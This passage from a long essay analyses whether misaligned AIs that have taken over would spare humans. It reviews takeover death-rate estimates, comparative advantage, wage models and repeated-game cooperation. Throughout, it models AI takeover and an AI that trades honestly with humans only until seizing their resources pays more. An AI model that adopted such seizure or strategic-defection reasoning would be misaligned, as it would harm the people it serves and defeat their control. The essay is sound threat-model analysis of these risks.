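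I think the more serious weakness of the comparison is that reserves protect species and landscapes but do very little for a particular wolf, which may be left to starve. An AI that conserved humanity in the same way could keep a few thousand people and let everyone else die.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Redwood Research's 2025 notes give figures for most of these possibilities. Greenblatt calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but they show each step. All the figures are conditional on misaligned AIs having already seized effectively all power.

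| Step | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| The AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive | 85% |
| A small motive would not be enough | 20% |
| A small motive exists and is enough | About 70% |
| The AIs have a large motive, worth over a thousandth of their resources | 30% |
| Industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people | 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction |
| Hostile motives kill many people | 8%, including a 4% chance of extinction |
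| The takeover itself kills people | 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction |
| **All causes together** | **About 50% of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction** |

The third row comes from multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent. Greenblatt then lowers the 20 percent chance of failure to 15, because the AI might have a large motive, which would override most of the reasons a small one might fail. He also makes a small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, which leaves about a one-in-four chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people.

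The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, or slightly less allowing for overlap, and he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points. The average death toll of 50 percent therefore includes many futures in which everyone dies and many in which nearly everyone survives.

The 85 percent matters most, and it rests less on the AIs' kindness than on the chance that outside parties would reward them for sparing us. Such rewards could work even if the AIs didn't care about humans at all. Greenblatt later attributed perhaps 60 percent of his confidence to rewards and 40 percent to the AIs' own caring. He also guessed that AIs had about a 35 percent chance of caring enough, for our sake alone, to use a ten-billionth of their resources to keep us alive. If we put 35 percent in the first row and leave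 the second as it is, the third falls from about 70 percent to 28 percent.

### Why others get different numbers

The reader who proposed the AI with a value for each star put the chance of even slight caring, including caring prompted by outside rewards, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If the first row of the table is 12.5 percent, the third row falls to 10 percent, and in that case industrial expansion alone would probably kill almost everyone. The reader's main reason was that we are considering only worlds where AIs have taken over, and a takeover is evidence that the AI's values went badly wrong. Making an AI care lastingly about humans would take a good deal of success at alignment, and developers who had managed that would probably have prevented the takeover.

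That is a good reason to lower the estimate, but it's less clear by how much. Developers might give an AI a slight concern for people and still fail to stop it from seizing power. The concern needed here is a billionth of the AI's motivation, and an AI with that much concern could still want power very much.

Levin, another critic of Greenblatt's estimate, expects the outcome to be closer to all or nothing. People who learned that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest lived on, the AI would have to care enough to seize power without killing but not enough to mind the deaths that followed. Levin also compares human defences to a hospital system, which keeps deaths low in a pandemic until it is overwhelmed and deaths rise sharply. Armies and power grids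 might similarly hold off an AI and then fail together.

Levin estimates a 29 percent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. In most of the good outcomes, no AI takes over. If one does, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die.

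An all-or-nothing pattern doesn't by itself raise the average, since a coin toss between everyone dying and no one dying also gives 50 percent. The higher figure depends on the claim that resistance would turn a takeover into a massacre. This seems plausible for an AI with a narrow lead, but less so for one that could move everybody into shelters before they could resist. Levin's other reason is that present AIs often defy people when they have lapsed into something like delusion or malice, and it applies to both kinds of AI. An AI in that condition might kill everyone even if that did it great harm, and however few galaxies it would give up by sparing them.

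Yudkowsky and Soares remain the most pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say it is overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. They don't claim certainty, and compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave him paralysed, and nobody would mention that possibility as a reason to drink.

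Greenblatt has also changed his own estimates. In an early comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* he put the chance that AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover at 50 percent, and he later cut it to about 20 percent. After publishing the 2025 notes he became more pessimistic again and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to perhaps 35 percent. I would not put much weight on the difference between 35 and 50 percent. The gap between 50 percent and near-certainty is more informative, because it reflects a disagreement about whether training leaves any lasting concern for people.

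### Survival without a say

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, treats human survival as the likely outcome of present trends and the loss of human control as permanent. People would live as well as their small share of resources allowed, while AIs kept nearly all of the reachable universe. The essay relies on a premise like Christiano's, that training on human writing gives AIs at least a slight concern for us. It compares this to how humans would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we probably wouldn't let die out if saving them were completely safe and took almost nothing.

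The essay also addresses how badly humans treat animals. It argues that species now die out mostly because saving them takes substantial resources or difficult coordination, and that farm animals suffer because people get something out of them. A mature superintelligence would need few resources to save humans and would have no use for them, so it would have neither motive for treating them badly. It would still have to care about humans enough not to discard them.

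Critics in the comments pointed to extinct species and the treatment of indigenous peoples. One agreed that billionaires pay for unusual things, and mentioned Jeff Bezos, who had the engines of the Apollo 11 rocket raised from the seabed for a museum. But Bezos chose what to preserve, and an AI with a similar whim might choose to store our brain scans.

The arrangement seems less fragile than another commenter thought. The commenter argued that an AI that valued us a little less would let us die and one that valued us a little more would share power. But a patient AI with no rivals might keep people alive by giving them a billionth of its resources, and it could give them a million times as much and still have 99.9 percent for itself. Between those amounts, there is plenty of room for an AI to keep humans comfortable without ever letting them decide anything that matters to it.

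## Could trade with humans keep paying off over time?

An indifferent agent will keep humans around only if it gets something back. Waser thought it would benefit because a game with humans could go on indefinitely and the gains would add up. People who share this hope often cite the theorem of comparative advantage, which shows that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

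### Hot dogs and buns

The theorem is the law of comparative advantage, which goes back to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Yudkowsky illustrates it in the MIRI essay on sunlight, then argues that it won't save us. In his example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
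| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 18 + 8 = 26 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 9 + 16 = 25 | 45 + 0 = 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five, although Freedonia is faster at making both.

Making one hot dog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, and takes Sylvania as long as making 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, which economists call a comparative advantage in hot dogs. Both countries are better off if Sylvania trades hot dogs to Freedonia for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns each, and in the example they trade at 2.

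### What the theorem leaves out

Working hours are the only scarce resource in this example. Nobody needs land or fuel, and the Sylvanians survive even if they don't earn enough to eat. The theorem compares trading with not trading, and doesn't cover taking the resources the other side needs to survive.

Suppose instead that ovens are scarce, each hour of work uses one oven for an hour, and Freedonia can copy its workers as a superintelligence could copy itself. Trading saves Freedonia one hour of oven time, while seizing Sylvania's ovens would gain it 50 hours, minus whatever it takes to run the extra workers. Freedonia would probably do better without the Sylvanians, even though Sylvania still has a comparative advantage in hot dogs.

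Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of America. Colonists traded widely with Native Americans, buying furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts at times accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal currency. But the colonists also took the land. Yudkowsky writes that the labor of the people living there "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

Yudkowsky also considers whether humans could buy their sunlight, and compares this to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. The sale would work only if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77 and couldn't get one more cheaply elsewhere. A superintelligence could make things for itself, so humans would have to turn sunlight into something it values more than whatever it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

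### Smith's case for well-paid human work

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known argument on the other side in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but thinks most people could still have good jobs, for the same reason that a venture capitalist who types faster than anyone else still hires a secretary. The venture capitalist's time is limited, and it is worth more spent on deals than on typing.

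AI has a limited amount of computing power. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. If the AI sees the patient, society gets $1,000 and gives up $2,000 of engineering. If the human sees the patient, the AI can do the engineering and society gets $2,200 in total, so the human keeps the job even though the AI is five times better at it.

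Readers told Smith he had failed to grasp how cheap computing would become. He answered that an economy with more AI would be richer and find more valuable uses for AI, so using it for a less valuable task would mean giving up more.

Smith makes an exception for energy. His argument needs a limit that applies to AI and not to humans. Chips fit because human brains don't use them, but humans and AI both use energy. If people could turn energy directly into more AI, AI owners might bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford food. On his blog, Noahpinion, Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households sometimes run short. He doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck, because chip factories are hard to build (the cost of a factory doubles about every four years), and he expects governments to step in if people start to starve.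 When he reposted the essay in 2026, he said the real economic danger was that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy", and he recommended legal limits on data centers.

This is a reasonable argument about AI that people own and governments regulate. Smith says he is assuming human ownership, and one of his worries is that AI might demand to own its means of production. A superintelligence that no one controlled would not be bound by such a law. It would also have time to build chip factories, so the shortage of chips would protect humans only for a while.

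### Wages at the price of computing

Economists have modeled what happens to wages when machines can do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy where AI can do any valuable work given enough computing, and where the supply of computing keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production might be an example of the first and live entertainment of the second. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

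*Y* = *A* (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is total computing, *H* is the computing needed to replace every human worker, and *A* is what a unit of computing produces. A worker earns *A* times the computing needed to replace them at the task that is hardest for machines. Wages therefore don't fall to zero, but they no longer grow with the economy, and labor's share of income, *H* / (*Q* + *H*), shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computing we might eventually have. On those figures, eight billion people would earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

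Smith's reply to his readers doesn't hold in Restrepo's model. As computing becomes abundant, the value of one more unit settles at *A*, so abundance alone doesn't keep pushing wages up. Better technology can keep raising them. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research too, each unit of computing or labor produces more as knowledge grows. His equations then imply that wages keep rising, but more slowly than output, so people could grow richer forever while earning a share of output that shrinks toward zero.

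The formula gives Waser's argument less support. An agent that owned all the computing would receive *AQ* whether humans worked or not, because competitive wages give workers the whole of *AH*. The same happens in Ricardo's example if Freedonia is so large that it has to make both goods itself. The price settles at Freedonia's own 2.25 buns per hot dog, and Sylvania gets the entire gain from trade. To gain anything, the larger side would have to pay less than the market wage, and how much less would depend on what each side could do if they failed to agree. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats this as a bargaining problem.

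Restrepo does find that total wages can't end up lower than before AI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He notes that this fails if the zone has to compete with AI for a scarce resource such as land. But he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that people own these things anyway, so their combined income from wages and land would still rise. The argument from ownership holds only while people's ownership is secure.

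*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a similar result by ranking tasks by how much computing they need. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing, which initially raises wages because workers become more productive at the tasks that remain. Once too few tasks remain, a unit of labor earns only what a unit of capital earns.

| Korinek and Suh's scenario | Wages |
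|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

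The scenarios in which wages keep rising require an endless supply of tasks that only humans can do. Even that isn't enough if production also depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh reran their slow scenario with a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income. In that run, wages peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor was no longer scarcer than capital.

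Wages could also fall too low to live on. Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but not necessarily enough to buy food. In the standard model he uses, if land receives 10 percent of income and technology stands still, multiplying both labor and capital by a million cuts wages by three quarters. If all workers were human, starvation would eventually shrink the workforce and push wages back up, but AI workers could keep multiplying until wages barely covered the cost of their energy, which might be much less than a human needs to live. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

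Humans might stay useful for physical work longer than for mental work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions so that tasks like moving about and handling objects take far more computing than logic or mathematics. In this version of the model, humans keep some essential jobs for a long time, or forever if computing stops growing or machines can never do the work. The last condition is hard to believe because human brains and muscles already do this work on about 100 watts.

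*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds other uses for people, such as checking what AI produces and telling it what to aim for, but calls these advantages precarious. They are also advantages in serving humans, and a superintelligence with its own goals wouldn't need us to tell it what we want. Society might also reserve what Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs" for humans, like those of priests and judges. These jobs would let people go on earning a living from one another, but they would give an indifferent agent no reason to keep us.

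### An economy that splits in two

In another model, humans and powerful AIs stop trading altogether. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) follows a fixed stock of money as it circulates among agents. Each agent chooses what share of its money to spend on its own products and on each of the others', and sticks to those shares. It wants the highest long-run average utility per period.

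When an agent buys from someone else, it gets a better product but gives up money that it may not fully get back. Suppose there are two agents, and the other spends all its money on your products. You end up with all the money if you buy only from yourself, but only half if you buy only from the other agent, so its products must be at least twice as good per dollar as yours. Cai and colleagues show that two agents trade in equilibrium only if each at least doubles its utility per dollar by buying from the other. Even then, not trading is also an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by being the only one to start.

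The paper's next model has two powerful AIs and two humans, and assumes that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either human. In every equilibrium, the AIs buy nothing from the humans. An AI that did could get better value and keep more of its money by buying its own products instead. The humans buy nothing from the AIs either, because money spent there would never come back to them.

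This result depends heavily on leaving out prices. Each dollar buys a fixed amount of utility, so a human can't win a customer by charging less, as Sylvania does to sell its hot dogs. This effectively rules out comparative advantage. The model also has no discounting and no growth in the money supply, both of which Cai and colleagues leave for later work. The possibility that trade ends because money flows only one way is still worth taking seriously, but the model is weak evidence that a superintelligence would refuse a good bargain. It also doesn't predict that humans would lose what they already have, since they go on trading with each other and nobody in the model can take their land.

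### Ants

Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that a common objection to the idea of trade with a superintelligence, that we don't trade with ants, rests on a mistake about why we don't. Ants could do plenty of work that we would pay for and can't get by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue into cracks. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace raises the payment to $5 to make the work worthwhile for the ants. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria every day for much less than human cleaners charge.

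She argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a very simple message, such as an offer of a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the house, would save us the trouble of killing them. A superintelligence could talk to us, so communication, at least, would not be an obstacle to trade.

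Grace is right that a huge difference in power doesn't make the weaker side useless. But her ants are valuable because they can do things that we can't, and she concedes that humans may eventually have no such skills to offer AI. She even wonders whether AI will want to trade with ants for longer than with us. Humans could always offer to get out of the way, as in the bargain with the honey. But they can make that trade only once for each place they leave, and it doesn't provide the continuing benefit that Waser had in mind.

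### When the gains add up

Whether trade pays over time depends on what the stronger side could do with the same resources. Suppose a partner yields *b* in every period, after its upkeep. If the agent seized the partner's resources, it would get a one-time gain of *k* and then *r* in every period from using them itself. With a discount factor of δ, a steady payoff of 1 per period is worth 1 + δ + δ² + ..., or 1 / (1 − δ), so the agent does better by keeping its partner when

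*b* / (1 − δ) > *k* + *r* / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

*b* − *r* > (1 − δ) *k*

In two example cases, the one-time gain is 50, but the partner is worth more than its resources in the first and less in the second.

| Partner | δ | Value of keeping it | Value of seizing its resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields 3; its resources would yield 2 | 0.95 | 60 | 90 |
| | 0.99 | 300 | 250 |
| | 0.999 | 3,000 | 2,050 |
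| Yields 2; its resources would yield 3 | 0.95 | 40 | 110 |
| | 0.99 | 200 | 350 |
| | 0.999 | 2,000 | 3,050 |

With the partner who yields 3, Waser is right. An impatient agent takes the 50, but any agent with a δ above 0.98 prefers to keep trading. With the partner who yields 2, patience increases the loss from keeping the partner. The agent loses 70 if its δ is 0.95 and 1,050 if its δ is 0.999, because the shortfall accumulates just as a benefit would.

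A more patient agent can have reason to attack a partner that a less patient one would leave alone. Suppose that seizing the resources of the partner who yields 2 means a fight, so the agent loses 50 at the start instead of gaining 50. With a δ of 0.95, seizure is worth 10 and trade is worth 40, so the agent leaves its partner alone. With a δ of 0.99, seizure is worth 250 and trade is worth 200, so it attacks.

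For a superintelligence that can harness the Sun's energy, *r* looks far larger than *b*. If human work is worth the computing it saves, as in Restrepo's model, we can compare it with the sunlight people use. On Bostrom's figures, the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 560,000 times the computing needed to match eight billion brains. Even if people lived in shelters, never slept, and used only the energy their bodies burn, they would use two and a half times as much energy as their work saved. Leaving Earth its sunlight would be worthwhile only if replacing a person took 560,000 times as much computing as matching a brain. That might be true of someone with a rare skill or piece of knowledge, but it's hard to see how it could be true of eight billion people at once.

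At the start, however, *b* is much larger than *r*. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second, and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts it at about 10²² in 2025. At Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for a brain, that would match between 10,000 and 100,000 people. An AI that killed everyone now would therefore lose nearly all the labor that builds its chips and runs its power stations.

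Each period, an agent can choose again whether to keep trading or seize everything. By waiting one period, it gains *b* − *r* and loses (1 − δ) *k* by delaying the one-time gain, so waiting is better when the same inequality holds. As its machines improve, *b* falls and *r* rises. A patient, indifferent agent could therefore trade honestly with humans for years, profit every year, and stop in the first year that the inequality failed.

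## When does repeated play make cooperation stable?

So far, the agent has decided whether to keep trading based on what its partner gives it. In a repeated game, the partner can also refuse to cooperate after the agent cheats, so the agent may lose more by cheating than it gains. People who call cooperation a stable strategy usually mean this. The evidence they cite most often comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

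### Axelrod's tournaments

For the first tournament, 14 researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma sent Axelrod programs to play it repeatedly, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, was the simplest entry and won by scoring the most points overall. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with 600 each for two players who always cooperate and 200 each for two who always defect.

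Tit for tat can never outscore the player it faces, because it defects only in reply. It won by getting good results with many different partners. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are never the first to defect, and they earned close to 600 points from one another. Axelrod thought tit for tat succeeded because it was nice, retaliated at once, forgave at once and was easy for the other player to understand.

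Tit for tat also won the second tournament, which had 63 programs. The entrants knew the results of the first tournament but not how long each match would last.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random moves. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. The field suited tit for tat, because many entrants had read about its first victory and designed their programs to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 programs, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, at 16th. Most of the programs above it were produced by machine learning, and these cooperated with one another and seemed to exploit weaker programs.

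Tit for tat's win also depended on how the tournament was scored. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) uses the first tournament's scores to work out what would have happened if three groups of five had played first and the group winners had then met in a final. There are 756,756 ways to draw the groups. Tit for tat won 11 percent of these tournaments, while the runner-up in Axelrod's version won 30 percent. The eight nice programs still won 99.7 percent between them, so the case for being nice is stronger than the case for tit for tat.

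However, all these players had equal power to hurt each other, and none could end a match by destroying its opponent.

### How much patience cooperation needs

Game theorists write *T* for the temptation payoff of 5, *R* for the 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation, *P* for the 1 that each gets when both defect, and *S* for the 0 that a lone cooperator gets. Suppose both players use permanent retaliation: they cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. A player who always cooperates gets *R* every round. A player who defects gets *T* once and *P* from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when

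*R* / (1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If defecting against a cooperator yielded only 3.001, the threshold would fall to about 0.0005, and almost any agent would be patient enough to cooperate. This is the strongest support game theory gives Waser's argument.

Tit for tat needs more patience because it forgives. A player facing it can defect, cooperate for one round while tit for tat retaliates, and then defect again, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation is at least as good as this only when

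δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*)

which is 2/3. There is another difficulty above that threshold. A player who has just been cheated, and who expects the other to go on playing tit for tat, would do better to overlook it, because retaliating sets off the same alternation of 5s and 0s. The threat that holds tit for tat together is therefore one that a calculating player wouldn't want to carry out. Permanent retaliation doesn't have this problem, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note, because once both sides expect defection forever, neither gains by cooperating alone.

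If the game might end, δ also has to include the chance of another round. An agent that values next year's payoffs at 0.99 of this year's, but thinks there is a 50% chance that its dealings with humans will be over by then, has an effective δ of 0.495, which is slightly too low for the threat of permanent retaliation to keep it cooperating.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when both players can foresee the last round. In a 200-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round 200, so both players defect in it. Since they will do so whatever happens in round 199, they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most programs in Axelrod's first tournament weren't written to follow this reasoning, although the entrants knew that matches lasted 200 rounds. A superintelligence might follow it, and would probably be better than humans at predicting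 which round with them would be its last useful one.

### Stable but unfair

Permanent retaliation can sustain many arrangements besides full cooperation. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, describes which ones. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any feasible division of payoffs can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, that minimum is 1.

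Suppose a superintelligence exploits humans in three rounds out of every five, and both sides cooperate in the other two. The superintelligence averages 4.2 a round and humans average 1.2. If either side departs from the pattern, the other defects forever, and both get 1 a round from then on. When both have a δ of at least 0.95, neither gains by departing. Humans accept this because 1.2 is more than 1. The pattern is an equilibrium, but so is one in which both sides always get 3, and so is always defecting.

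The theorem doesn't predict which of these equilibria the players will reach, a problem that Conitzer and Oesterheld consider unsolved. They also warn that cooperation can be brittle. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, players in a social network punish those who cheated their neighbours. As conditions gradually worsen, the largest group that can sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from everyone to no one. Years of steady cooperation would therefore be poor evidence that it could survive another small change.

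### Stability in a population

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton concluded in 1981 that tit for tat was evolutionarily stable, so a few newcomers could not displace a population that used it. Boyd and Lorberbaum disagreed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987). A pure strategy never chooses at random.

Tit for tat can lose ground when two other strategies are present. The first is more forgiving and retaliates only after two defections in a row. Among tit for tat players, it earns exactly what everyone else earns, so nothing drives it out. The second plays tit for tat but defects in the first round. Ordinary tit for tat falls into alternating retaliation with it and averages 2.5 points per round. The forgiving strategy loses the first round against it but gets 3 points in every later round, so the forgiving strategy spreads at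 the expense of tit for tat if matches are long enough.

The two results use different standards of stability. A population playing tit for tat can prevent a single kind of rare invader from doing better, but it can't always get rid of one that does equally well. Conditional cooperators can also withstand larger invasions than other strategies that are stable in this weaker sense, which makes cooperation fairly hard to dislodge. But García and van Veelen showed in 2018 that some sequence of invaders can undermine any equilibrium of the repeated game, so populations keep moving between more and less cooperation.

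If one of two tit for tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. In a very long game with occasional mistakes, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average only 2.25 points per round. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported the success of a simple rule that handles mistakes better. A player using it repeats their last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0. After a mistaken defection, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation.

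When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the overall rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent. Tit for tat lost its lead, and the new winner cooperated slightly less often than the average program.

Mistakes can also make a pure strategy evolutionarily stable, because they can produce any history of moves, so the strategy's response to each one matters. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, the strategy has to be the best reply to itself after every possible history. Some cooperative strategies can meet that condition, but defecting every time meets it too.

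### Extortion and generosity

William Press and Freeman Dyson found in 2012 that one player in the repeated game can force an unequal split without the other's agreement. One of their strategies cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
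| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, the extorter's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does. The other player scores highest by always cooperating, which gives them an average of 1.91 a round and the extorter 3.73. If they learn by trial and error, doing more of whatever raises their score, they will end up always cooperating.

The victim can refuse by always defecting, which leaves both players with 1 point a round. The victim then loses 0.91 points a round and the extorter loses 2.73, so a victim who can hold out has a good deal of bargaining power. But these figures come from a game between equals. If humans could lower a superintelligence's score by only a millionth of a point by refusing, it could safely ignore them.

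Extortion does badly when extorters meet. Each tries to score three times as far above 1 as the other, which is possible only if both score exactly 1. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in 2013 that generous strategies, which let their partners score slightly more than they do, do better in evolving populations. Yandell's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* reported that another group found the same year that a selfish strategy failed over time when the population evolved. When Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's field with one that Stewart and Plotkin had used, a generous strategy again came first, and the extorters were not concentrated at the top of the rankings.

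These results are encouraging for populations in which extorters often deal with one another. A single superintelligence that extorted humans would never meet another extorter. Several superintelligences might learn to be generous to one another, but they could recognise humans and treat them differently.

### When one player is stronger

With unequal players, each side has its own payoffs and therefore its own threshold. Write *g* for what the stronger side gains by defecting once, which is *T* − *R*. Write *L* for what it loses in every later round because the weaker side has stopped cooperating, which is *R* − *P*. The condition for permanent retaliation becomes

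δ ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

| Gain from one defection (*g*) | Loss in each later round (*L*) | Lowest δ at which the stronger side cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0 | None |

Whether repeated play makes cooperation stable depends on how much a player gains by defecting compared with what it loses afterward. Sparing humans may take only a billionth of a superintelligence's resources, but if humans can't lower its payoff at all, repetition won't stop it from taking that billionth.

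If an agent is considering seizing its partner's resources and the partner cannot retaliate, this condition is the same as the earlier one, *b* − *r* ≥ (1 − δ)*k*. Retaliation can make a large difference. In the earlier example, the partner yielded 2 a period, while seizing its resources would yield 3 a period plus a one-time gain of 50, so no amount of patience made the agent keep the partner. Suppose, though, that the survivors of a seizure could do 4 worth of damage every period, starting with the next. The agent would then get −1 a period instead of 3 from that point on, and any agent with a δ above about 0.944 would leave its partner alone.

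That protection requires survivors who can do the damage. In Axelrod's tournaments, a program that was cheated always got to play the next round. A superintelligence might defect in a way that leaves nobody able to respond. Conitzer and Oesterheld make a similar point about nuclear war, which the two sides would fight only once.

### An experiment with unequal players

In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) worked out how inequality affects cooperation and then tested their predictions on people. In the two-player version of their game, each player receives some tokens every round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply each player's contribution by that player's productivity, which is between 1 and 2, and then divide the pot equally. If a player with a productivity of 1.6 puts in 10 tokens, each player receives 8 from that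 contribution. The contributor therefore loses 2 tokens, while the pair as a whole gains 6.

Write *e* for a player's tokens and *r* for productivity (not the yield of seized resources here). Player 1 will keep contributing everything, under threat of permanent retaliation by player 2, when

δ*r*₂*e*₂ / 2 ≥ (1 − *r*₁/2)*e*₁

The left side is the future benefit that player 2 can withhold, and the right side is what player 1 saves by keeping its own tokens. The same condition must hold with the players swapped. If both have a productivity of 1.6 and equal tokens, a δ of 0.25 is enough. If one has three times as many tokens as the other, the richer player needs a δ of at least 0.75. Once the richer player has more than 80 percent of the tokens, full cooperation is impossible, however patient the players are. Hauser and colleagues prove that every game of this general kind has such a limit.

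In the experiment, 436 people recruited online played in random pairs. Each pair shared 100 tokens a round for at least 20 rounds, after which every round had a 50 percent chance of being the last. Players knew each other's tokens and productivity. The table gives results for the 203 pairs that finished, along with the δ that the formula requires for full cooperation.

| Tokens (players 1 and 2) | Productivity (players 1 and 2) | δ required | Share of tokens contributed | Surplus over the initial tokens |
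|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | None is enough | 45.5% | 23.1% |

People contributed least in the two treatments where, according to the formula, cooperation requires the most patience. When the richer player was also less productive, that player contributed 39.7 percent of their tokens and earned 79.5 a round, while the poorer partner contributed 62.9 percent and earned 43.5. People still cooperated to some extent in these treatments, perhaps because they care about fairness as well as money.

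A superintelligence would presumably be both richer and more productive than humans, and that combination gave the highest surplus. But at productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, full cooperation becomes impossible when the more productive player has more than about 93 percent of the tokens, and a superintelligence's share of resources could be far larger than that.

The limit applies only to players who contribute everything they have. If both players contribute the same number of tokens, the condition for stable cooperation doesn't depend on their total wealth. With a productivity of 1.6 each, a δ of 0.25 is enough even when one player is a billion times richer. Some people in the experiment did this. When the richer player was less productive, both players contributed exactly 25 tokens in 12.4 percent of rounds, which was everything the poorer one had and a third of what the richer one had. So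 a superintelligence could keep up a small exchange with humans, as long as what it gets back is worth more to it than what it puts in.

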